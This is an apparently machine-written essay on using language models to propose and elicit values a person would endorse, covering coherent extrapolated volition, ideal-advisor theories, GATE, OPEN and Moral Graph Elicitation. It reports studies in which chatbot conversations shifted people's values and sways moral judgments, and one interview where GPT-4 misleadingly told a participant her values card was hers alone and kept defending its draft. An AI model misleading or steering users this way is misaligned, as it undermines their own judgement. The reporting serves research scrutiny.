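# Using language models to propose new values a person would endorse

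## What it means to extrapolate a person's values

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Its developers then train it on example answers and on people's comparisons of its outputs, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Such a model can read what a person says they value and write statements that the person never made but might accept. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) suggest that a model that finds deeper values the user would agree with could answer better than one that follows the instruction alone, because the user may not know everything that matters in the situation.

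A value item is a short statement of something a person holds important. The person gives the stated items, and a model writes generated items, which the person has not stated. Extrapolation means going from the stated items to others that the stated items neither contain nor strictly imply. A person endorses an item if they see it and agree that it expresses what they value.

Suppose a woman called Marta gives five stated items:

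1. I want people to tell me the truth even when it hurts.
2. I keep my promises, including small ones.
3. My daughter should be free to make her own mistakes.
4. I would rather do one thing well than three things badly.
5. I don't want praise for work I know is poor.

A model could reply "I prefer a painful truth to a comforting lie", which paraphrases her first item, or "If my doctor has bad news, I want to hear it", which her first item implies. It could offer a platitude, such as "I want to treat the people around me with respect". Or it could write, "When a friend is about to make what I think is a mistake, I want to say so once and then leave the decision to them."

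The paraphrase and the implication are not new. The platitude is new in the strict sense, since nothing on Marta's list implies it, but her agreement would tell us almost nothing about her, because nearly everyone agrees with it. The sentence about the friend is new, because wanting to hear the truth does not commit Marta to telling it. It is also informative, because many people with the same five items on their lists would say that a good friend keeps arguing.

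The implication can still be useful, because people do not work out all the consequences of what they say. Marta might object to the sentence about the doctor, in which case she meant her first item less strictly than she worded it. But this only checks the existing items and does not add a new one.

A good summary of Marta's list only restates what is on it, so nothing in it would surprise her. In prediction, somebody else writes a question with fixed answers, such as whether a white lie is acceptable, and the model guesses which answer Marta would give. A researcher can then score the guess against her real answer. Extrapolation also requires guessing Marta's response, but the model must first write the statement she would respond to. Because that statement is new, there is no recorded answer to score the guess against.

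Klingefjord and colleagues quote platitudes, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", that surfaced as shared values in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles for a model from an online public vote. To avoid such platitudes, they follow the philosopher Charles Taylor and count as values only the criteria people use in making choices, and only those that matter beyond their usefulness. Someone picking a restaurant to meet an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion shows what that person cherishes. The sentence about Marta's friend passes this test because it tells her what to do in a recognisable situation, which "respect" does not.

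### Novelty against fidelity

A model that seeks only Marta's agreement does best by repeating her. So the task needs a condition that keeps the output away from what she has already said:

ĝ = argmax P(g | S) over all g, subject to d(g, S) ≥ δ

S is the set of stated items, and g is any candidate sentence. P(g | S) is the estimated probability that the person endorses g, given S. The distance d(g, S) is how far g is from the stated items, and is zero if g repeats them or strictly follows from them. The threshold δ is the smallest distance the designer will accept. "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest value, which is ĝ.

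Novelty therefore trades off against fidelity, because raising δ only removes candidates. The best attainable probability of agreement can fall or stay level but cannot rise. A bolder version of the item about the friend, such as "I tell friends the truth whether or not they ask", goes further beyond the list and is more likely to be wrong about her. Generated items drift when they depart from what the person would endorse on reflection, and each extra step of inference can introduce more drift.

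The formula has a gap, illustrated here with invented numbers. The fourth column gives the share of people in general who would endorse the sentence, a rough measure of its generic appeal.

| Candidate | P(g \| S) | d(g, S) | People in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.98 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Implication | 0.92 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Item about the friend | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
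| Platitude | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With no threshold, the paraphrase ranks first. With δ at 0.3, the platitude ranks first, because it is far from Marta's list and almost certain to please her. Subtracting the general rate of agreement from hers gets rid of the platitude, but without the threshold the paraphrase ranks first again. The item about the friend ranks first only when the designer uses both the threshold and the subtraction.

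Distance is also hard to measure. A measure that is easy to compute, such as the difference between numerical representations of two sentences, mostly picks up differences in wording and topic. It could easily score the sentence about the doctor as new just because Marta never mentioned doctors.

### Three readings of a person's real will

P(g | S) is the probability that Marta endorses an item, but it doesn't specify when she endorses it or how much she has thought about it first. What someone "really" wants can mean what they endorse now, what they would endorse on reflection, or what their behavior shows they want.

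Current endorsement is the easiest to observe, because we can show Marta the item and ask her. Reflective endorsement is endorsement that survives more information, time and argument. For example, Marta's endorsement of "I want to hear every criticism of my work the same day" would not be reflective if she tried it for a month, found that same-day criticism made her defensive and that she learned less from it, and dropped the item.

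A person's behaviour can conflict with both their immediate and their considered judgement. Marta agrees at once that her daughter should choose her own university course, and still agrees after a week's thought, but then fills in her daughter's application herself. A model given only her behaviour might propose the value "I want my daughter to go on needing me", which fits what she did but which she would indignantly reject.

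Conduct like Marta's with the application form is a good reason to ask someone about a stated value, but poor evidence for telling them what they want when they deny it. Railton observes in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003) that we would not believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed the slightest urge to be honest when it was easy. This test is rightly weak, since it rules out only professed values that never show in how a person lives, and Marta's single lapse is nothing like that. On action-based theories of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, to want something is to be disposed to act for it, and a stronger desire can block the action. Marta may value her daughter's freedom but fear a missed deadline more.

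A system that proposes value items should aim for reflective endorsement, though current endorsement is the practical measure. Nobody can observe reflective endorsement directly, so some researchers have models simulate the reflection, and tests of endorsement need more evidence than one affirmative answer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A well-known AI safety paper, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), describes the idea of acting on what people would want after reflection. He proposed that a machine far more powerful than its makers should work out what humankind would want under better conditions, and start from that.

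In Yudkowsky's opening case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Getting from decision to volition takes a procedure that starts with knowledge of Fred's mind, adds facts he lacks, and estimates what he would then want. Yudkowsky calls the middle of this procedure "something complicated" and warns that labelling a process "volition-extrapolating" does not make it so.

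The definition then adds four conditions. The first is that people know more, as Fred would if he saw into the boxes. The second is that they think faster. Given another week, someone with an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would see a simpler plan and prefer it. The third is that they are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that he must protect others from him. His real motive is hatred, which he himself rejects as a reason for killing, and if he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth is that people have grown up farther together, because extrapolating a mind alone in a padded cell would leave out how company and argument change it.

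The other clauses cover how to combine the wishes of many people. The machine acts where their extrapolated wishes converge and leaves options open where they do not. It weighs the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. The procedure also follows people's wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated and interpreted, so it may rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky starts from humanity as a whole out of caution, because a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, while a purely individual one could never revise the rules that connect them.

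Much of the vocabulary applies to a single person's value items. "Spread" is unpredictability in the result, and "muddle" is self-contradiction. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At a short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. The item about Marta's friend, if it is right, is at a short distance. Ten years of moral philosophy might lead her to conclude that promises are a mistake, but an item saying so would be useless to her now.

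Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should stay at short distance, because our guesses about each other are too unreliable and our urge to run other people's lives for their own good is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky exempts the superintelligent machine from this rule because he thinks different precautions apply to it. A language model with five sentences from Marta is much more like the human helper than like that machine, which would work from a detailed model of each mind. When spread and muddle are high, he advises that the machine leave the problem open or call a programmer rather than guess. A language model should not guess in such cases either, and it can ask Marta.

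Yudkowsky suspected that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". By contrast, proposing value items depends on showing them to the person, so Marta reads each one and can refuse it.

### Ideal advisors and their critics

Philosophers had already developed similar theories to answer a different question, which is what makes something good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry divides the answers into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective lists. Ideal-advisor theories refine the desire theories. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, a post by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton, and connects it to Yudkowsky's proposal.

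If my good is whatever I would want when fully informed, then looking up the time of a film is no good to me, since a fully informed version of me already knows it. Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an advisor. He imagines A-plus, a version of a person A who has full knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He then asks what A-plus would want himself to want if he were in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so Lonnie-Plus would have him want clear liquids.

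Railton also describes how people come to want what is in their interest without an advisor. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, buys more, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. If people learn their interests by such trial and error, they should usually judge those interests better than third parties do. Railton doesn't claim to have confirmed this prediction, but it still gives a reason to let Marta's verdict on an item override the model's.

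Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. One of his objections, as crazy88 and the co-author present it, is that a person's outlook changes, so each of us has many idealised selves who give conflicting advice. Marta's advisor at 45 might approve the item about the friend, while her advisor at 70, having lost two friends that way, might not.

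Other objections concern the experience an advisor would need. Sobel holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may spoil their judgement of another. The advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembers every life no longer sees any of them as the person living it did, and the process might drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to a far better condition might even decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

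The LessWrong post answers that these theories try to define a person's good, while an extrapolation only has to discover it with tolerable accuracy. It suggests simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade, which addresses the objection about too many voices and doesn't require amnesia. The post concedes that the last objection may survive. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, also finds the argument weakest in its premise that the judge must never err. Yudkowsky, commenting under the crazy88 post, questioned whether living a life always improves one's judgement of it, since a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea.

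These replies help a system that proposes value items, because it can tolerate mistakes that its user will catch. The problem of many voices remains in practice, because Marta may not always endorse what she endorsed at 45, so somebody has to ask her again.

Connie Rosati's objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review, apply more directly to Marta's case. In one example, a person freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand the discomfort this causes. If she has none herself, she may not care what the empathetic advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubts that a single advisor could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention and one of determined insensitivity, and still have a personality of its own that prefers one of them.

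Norlin replies that the problem comes from requiring all the information there is. An account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati. Rosati also objects that such theories identify people with their present motives and so ignore their ideals. Beaulieu responds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives. On that view, Marta's belief in her daughter's freedom is part of her even on the day she fills in the form.

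David Enoch used the example of a watch to question why anyone should idealise a person's desires at all. We change a watch's battery because the watch may show the wrong time. If its reading determined the time, we would have no reason to change the battery. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for them, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends idealisation on the grounds that information gives people a truer picture of what an option would be like. Tasters clean their palates between ice creams for a similar reason, and nobody needs to know the right flavour in advance. By that standard, facts about how Marta's friends take unasked advice would improve her judgement of the item, but a speech written to win her over would not, even if it succeeded.

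## Generating questions and test cases for the person to judge

If a model can't tell whether Marta would leave a friend alone after one warning, it can ask her. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure for this, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model writes new questions or cases, and the person judges them.

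Older methods leave more of the work to the person. People can label only examples that somebody has already collected, or they can write a paragraph of instructions, which requires them to foresee every awkward case. GATE gives the language model GPT-4 the subject and the conversation so far, and prompts it to write the question that would reveal the most beyond what the person has already answered. GATE adds the person's answer to the conversation, and the model writes the next question. At the end, GATE uses a second prompt, which includes the whole conversation, to estimate how likely the person is to say yes to a new case.

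One of the subjects was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The researchers tried three kinds of question:

- Open questions. The model asked one participant how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread. The participant replied that stealing is wrong, but that stealing bread to survive is not immoral.
- Yes-or-no questions. Is it ethical to steal the bread if you can afford it but the shop is closed? No, wrote a participant, because that damages the shop.
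- Invented edge cases. Suppose the bread belongs to a large corporation that would never notice, and you are not starving yourself but want to feed your family. A participant probably wouldn't mind that, but would mind if the aim was to get back at the corporation.

Open questions cover the widest range but can be vague or tiring to answer. Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer but can still be abstract. Edge cases are concrete and can bring out a distinction that nobody asked about, as the corporation case did with motive.

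### The GATE experiment

The experiment had 388 participants, with roughly 20 to 30 for each method in each of three domains: which online articles a person wants to read, when stealing bread is ethical, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes giving preferences and then judged a set of test cases. These judgements were held out, so the model had to predict them without seeing them.

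If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. After every minute, the researchers calculated how much the score had changed from its level before any questions. They then took the area under the curve of these changes, so a method that learned quickly scored higher. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the articles domain, two more groups labelled existing news articles, which a program picked either at random or for variety.

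All three kinds of question did better than asking none, though for email addresses only the improvement from edge cases was statistically significant. GATE did better than the self-written paragraph in six of the ten comparisons of final score that Li and colleagues report, and in seven of ten when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every domain, but for stealing bread the groups were too small to rule out chance. So questions have not been proven better than a person's own account on the one moral subject, which the researchers themselves call very simplistic.

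Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less. They also overestimated how well their paragraph covered their preferences. Their ratings of its coverage, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread after they saw the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Marta's five stated items probably have similar gaps, and she might not notice them until she saw a case they didn't settle.

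All of this tests prediction after questioning. Nobody showed the participants a new statement of what they valued and asked whether they endorsed it.

### Choosing the most informative question

GATE's prompt asks for the most informative question, but nothing in the procedure calculates which one that is. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the calculation in a system called OPEN. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

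EIG(q) = H[θ] − E[H[θ | y, q]]

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, q for a question and y for the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a certainty has none. E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. The formula therefore takes the present uncertainty about the person and subtracts the uncertainty that should remain after the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, work with an equivalent form:

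EIG(q) = H[y | q] − E[H[y | θ, q]]

This is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if we already knew the person's preferences.

Suppose that Marta is equally likely to be someone who warns a friend once and someone who keeps arguing. The model has two candidate questions, with invented probabilities:

| Question | Yes, if she warns once | Yes, if she keeps arguing | Entropy of answer now | Entropy if preferences known | EIG |
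|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your friend heard your warning and signs the bad lease tomorrow. Would you raise it again tonight? | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Would you give such a warning in person rather than by phone? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits |

Marta is equally likely to answer yes or no to either question, so a program that looked only for the least predictable answer could not choose between them. But either answer about the lease moves the odds on what kind of friend she is from 50:50 to 90:10, while an answer about the phone moves them only to 60:40. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films, where the answer is hard to guess but no use. A platitude also scores close to zero, because Marta would agree with it whichever kind of friend she is.

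To apply the formula, OPEN needs an explicit model of the person. GPT-4 first lists ten features of the domain, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The program represents a person's preferences as one weight per feature, and starts with many possible sets of weights that vary more on the features GPT-4 ranked higher. Each question offers two options with two features each, which allows 990 different pairs. The program finds the pair with the highest expected gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two invented examples. When the person chooses, the program gives more credence to the weights that made that choice likely. It does so with a standard formula for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model:

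P(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b))

φ(a) lists the features of option a, and θ·φ(a) adds up the weights of those it has. The function σ converts the difference between the two totals into a probability.

Handa and colleagues tested each version of their system on about 40 people, who answered questions for five minutes. Each version then predicted people's choices in 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The full system did best. Results were worse when GPT-4 chose the pairs without the calculation, or when GPT-4 made the predictions from the same answers. They were worse still when people read the bare feature lists without GPT-4's wording. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions worked much better than pairs, but not as well as the full system. One participant complained that the chatbot asking open questions missed much of the input, as though it had its own "agenda".

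The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN learned. This matters for lists of values because Marta can say that honesty and her daughter's freedom are both important to her, or even which is more important, without saying how much of one she would give up for the other.

However, OPEN is seriously limited as a way of finding new values because it can only learn weights for the ten features on GPT-4's list, which is fixed before the first question. If "leaves decisions to others" is not on the list, no answers will uncover it.

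### Questions and conclusions

A generated item should be very likely to be true of Marta if it is used as a conclusion about her, but it is most useful as a question when her answer is in doubt and would settle something about her values. The item about warning a friend once has an invented probability of 0.75, so a system that added such items to her list without asking would be wrong one time in four. Asking her takes a few seconds, and a "no" is informative too.

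The model's questions can also be more speculative than its conclusions, since it can ask about stealing bread from a corporation without predicting that anyone would do it.

Marta's answer to a case is not yet a value item, because several values could explain it. If she says she would not bring up the lease again, she may respect her friend's right to decide, dislike quarrels, or think that one warning fulfills her duty. Somebody has to write the principle, and she has to judge it separately from the case. GATE produces a transcript and OPEN produces a set of weights, but only the interview used to make values cards produces a written value.

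### Elicitation since 2024

Both studies relied on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The more recent *BED-LLM* does without OPEN's fixed list of features. Its language model writes hypotheses about the person as ordinary text, filters out those that contradict earlier answers, and calculates the expected gain of several multiple-choice questions. The filter is important because models often propose hypotheses that the conversation has already ruled out. In a game of 20 Questions, GPT-4o identified the animal 45% of the time with a plain prompt and 93% with the full method, but only 25% without the filter. A system working from Marta's answers should run the same check before it proposes anything.

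Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences, using a language model to play 200 users from written profiles. Five questions chosen by expected gain produced better recommendations than plain prompting, though the improvement was smaller than in the game. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about that person's future answers, which a specially trained model simulates. The method uses no description of the person, and it beat its baselines in both opinion polling and 20 Questions.

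Calculating the gain for every candidate question is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with expected information gain as the reward, so that it learns to ask good questions directly. This more than doubled a small model's success at 20 Questions, with less than a twenty-fifth of the computation BED-LLM needs to run. A model twice the size improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The researchers also tested the method on medical diagnosis, but not on values.

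*Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, an untested proposal on gwern's website, would train a model on questionnaires about personality and morals. It would score a question by how much the answer helps the model identify which respondent gave it, so platitudes would score poorly too.

Without such methods, models tend to ask too little. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to find out how simulated users liked things explained. The models could ask up to five questions but averaged about one and a half. In 29% of model and task combinations, their answers suited the user worse than answers written with no attempt at personalisation. Asking more questions was associated with better results. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports a more favourable finding, that models could generally uncover hidden preferences in conversation,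 though their success varied widely with the task.

More conversation does not always help, though. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each. A model given the interviews predicted their value-laden decisions no better than a model given no information about them, and no better than guessing the majority's answer. For most errors, the transcript contained nothing that favoured one option over the other. The paper concludes that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than the rules by which they decide.

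The difference from GATE is probably what the questions were about. GATE's questions and test cases were both about stealing bread. If a value item is meant to guide what Marta does when a friend is about to make a mistake, the model should ask her about friends and mistakes, and an hour of questions about her childhood may be wasted.

### The person's time and the pull on their answers

Li, Tamkin and colleagues write the general aim as minimising α·C + β·A, averaged over people. C is the time and effort the person spends, A is how far the model's predictions disagree with the person's own judgements, and α and β weight the two. Their experiment fixed the time at five minutes. Expected information gain leaves C out, so a program that follows it needs a stopping rule, or it will ask the question about the phone once it has used up the better ones. In *PrefDisco*, performance levelled off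 after about three to five turns, but the users were simulated, so the result doesn't account for boredom. Too many questions also defeat the purpose, because if Marta has to judge every case, the model is no longer extrapolating.

Asking people questions can also change their answers. The GATE paper compared people who had used GATE with people who had written their own paragraph, and found no difference in how often they said yes to each test case. But the groups were small, and nobody measured the same person before and after GATE.

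In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The models' prompt named no values and included an instruction not to recommend anything. Compared with those who read the summary, the people who talked to a model still moved towards personal over social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the movement was towards self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which involved no AI.

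The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may account for some of the shift. The wording of participants' advice was also closer to what their own chatbot had written than to what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. So if Marta states a new value just after a conversation, some of the phrasing may be the model's, even if the model didn't try to persuade her. Since the shift in priorities faded within one task, it would be sensible to show her the item again another day, with no conversation beforehand.

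## Values cards and suggested wiser values

Someone still has to write down the value behind Marta's answers to test cases. Klingefjord and colleagues developed Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), which does this through an interview and then asks people whether another value would be an improvement. They built it to collect values from a large group to train a chatbot on. Their study therefore tests how well a model can put someone's value into words, and whether people accept a model's case for moving from one value to another. It does not test new items written for one person.

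### From an interview to a card

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and GPT-4 then interviewed them.

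People who are asked about their values usually reply with slogans, rules or goals. GPT-4 instead interviewed participants to find their attentional policies, which are the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. It usually started by asking what the participant paid attention to in similar choices. If the participant replied with a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If the participant was stuck, it could ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired and what that person would notice.

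GPT-4 then had to check that the policies were constitutive, meaning that the person sees attending to them as part of living well. This rules out merely useful criteria, such as whether a restaurant is open. Another prompt turned the policies into a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list. The participant could ask for changes to the card.

In a talk about the method, Klingefjord said the title and summary are unimportant because the value is in the list. When choosing to be honest, one person notices whether she can fully stand behind her words, another checks whether listeners might take them to mean something stronger than she intended, and a third asks whether her evidence is good enough. All three would say they value honesty, but they would get different cards. Marta's wish to hear the truth even when it hurts doesn't show which of these she wants from people, so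 a model should have this information before it extrapolates from that item.

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder. Asked for a personal story, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been and that she had not considered the full outcome. Now she thinks about how others would feel, and reads the Bible when she doesn't know what to do. Slightly reworded, her card was:

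> **Religious Adherence**
>
> Help users keep to their religious beliefs. Pay attention to:
> - situations in which those beliefs guide a decision
> - feelings of loyalty and blessing from following religious principles
> - actions that fit the beliefs
> - what happens when someone departs from them

She approved of it only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, which was misleading because the project was collecting values for a shared model. She refused again. GPT-4 then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The interview ended without a revised card.

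The card had already drifted from what she endorsed. It covers every religion, which she had twice objected to, and leaves out the most personal things she said, about fear and about thinking of other people. She was allowed to edit the card, but this didn't help because the interviewer kept defending its draft.

The system also merged cards. When a participant's new card seemed to mean the same as an earlier card from someone else's interview, the system showed them the earlier card. When asked afterwards, 95% said the shared card represented them well. This isn't surprising, because the matching was meant to be strict, but it shows that people can feel well represented by a text that wasn't based on their own words.

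### Stories about becoming wiser

The second half of MGE is the closest to extrapolation, because it starts from a value somebody holds and suggests another. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" for a particular person and context. A person considers value A wiser than value B in context c if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in c. This might be because A clarifies what was really important about B, an idea from Charles Taylor, or because A balances B against other important values, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

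Other changes of value are only shifts in focus. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has decided that something else matters, and the new value doesn't explain what was right about the old one. By contrast, a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity may feel that both were about a sense of achievement, and that igniting curiosity is a better way to reach it.

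The item about Marta's friend would count as a gain by this definition. Warning a friend once and then leaving the decision to them balances honesty against the freedom to make mistakes, both of which are on her list. This suggests a way to generate new items, by taking two stated items that can conflict and writing a value that settles when each applies. In MGE, however, the value at each end of a move comes from a participant's interview, and the model writes only the link between them.

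To write these links, GPT-4 first grouped cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it wrote down what both values were really about, what moving to the second clarified about the first, and how each attentional policy changed. It then turned these notes into a short first-person story. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to push through routines and often felt exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of happy reading, and the narrator concluded that curiosity brings more enjoyable and lasting growth.

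Each participant read three stories that the system chose because they were close to the participant's own card. For each story, they said whether the person had become wiser or answered "not sure". If most said yes, the pair of values became a link in the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others, and in what context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first account of the trial, adds that the researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of 71 possible links with enough votes, they dropped only two because of disagreement about direction.

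The way the stories are written makes that level of agreement less impressive. The astronomy story has a tired narrator, a happy discovery and no drawbacks. A model could just as easily write about someone whose enthusiasm for astronomy faded after a month, and who finished the course only because of a strict routine. If participants approved of both stories, their votes would mostly measure GPT-4's storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report comparing opposing stories like these. They admit that the method is open to bias from the model, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

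Later research gives more reason to worry. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, even when the advice came without an argument. So a participant who agrees with a reasoned story may not be responding to the reasons. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next task, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report changes that persisted. If Marta reads a persuasive story on Monday, it might still influence her answer when she is asked again on Friday.

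### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% reached a values card, including people who had started with slogans. Merging left 85 values, with 100 links between them.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Those whose first message was more ideological were just as likely to think their values expressed what they cared about. However, the survey asked about the values they had "submitted and voted for" together, so we can't separate people's opinion of their own card from their opinion of the wiser values in the stories. For comparison, two groups of 300 used Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. MGE scored higher on every relevant question. This is decent evidence that people prefer the interview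 to a vote, though the Meaning Alignment Institute notes that they were judging only the process and had not used a model trained on the result. It expects satisfaction to fall once a moral graph has consequences that some people dislike.

The trial's other headline figure is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. Participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. An appendix instead gives 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own.

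These are very different results for extrapolation. Marta could think it fair that other people ranked her value second and still keep it, just as voters can accept losing an election without changing their minds. If 89% had preferred a value they had never stated to the one they had just worked out in an interview, that would be some of the best evidence that people endorse suggested values. But the appendix refers back to the section that describes the question about fairness, so it is safer to read the 89% as a result about fairness.

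The links also affected whose values ranked highest. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which passes votes along a chain. If one person says that A is wiser than B and another says that D is wiser than A, both votes count toward D. In the abortion scenario, 60 interviews were with people who said they had had or considered an abortion. They produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews. As more participants voted, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

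This is one value in one scenario, and 22% of 60 interviews is only about 13 people. The result still suggests where new values for an individual could come from. A system working for Marta could look for people who have been in her position, such as someone who lost a friend by repeating the same warning, and offer her one of their values.

### Whether the cards are general or generic

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values cards to apply beyond the question that prompted them. To test whether they did, they showed participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. The researchers take the similar rates as evidence that the cards generalise.

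The same numbers would appear if the cards had generic appeal. A card about helping people think clearly would do equally well in every scenario, but so would a card about being kind. It is odd that a card about advising a pregnant girl suits her question no better than a card about rioters' weapons does. An interview that finds what matters in a particular choice should produce a card that does at least slightly better in the scenario it came from.

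The way the system picked the cards makes this worse. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. Half the pool was therefore chosen for its popularity, and the similarity ranking would tend to remove cards from other scenarios that were obviously out of place. A card about religious conscience had little chance of being shown to someone whose own card was about accurate reporting.

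Participants turned down more than 60% of the cards they saw, which would be surprising if the cards were pure platitudes. But they were picking from a set of six and may have stopped after the two or three they liked best, so the rejections aren't strong evidence that the cards were more than platitudes. A breakdown by card would help more than the averages. If the same few cards won in all three scenarios, that would point to generic appeal. If different cards transferred to different scenarios for reasons people could explain, the cards would be general in a useful way. The published figures don't distinguish these possibilities, and the trial had no control for generic appeal.

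Another problem is that the cards describe how a chatbot should answer a stranger, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation. Marta might want a chatbot to stay neutral about her friend's lease but think it would be cowardly to stay neutral herself.

### Readable values and an AI that adds to them

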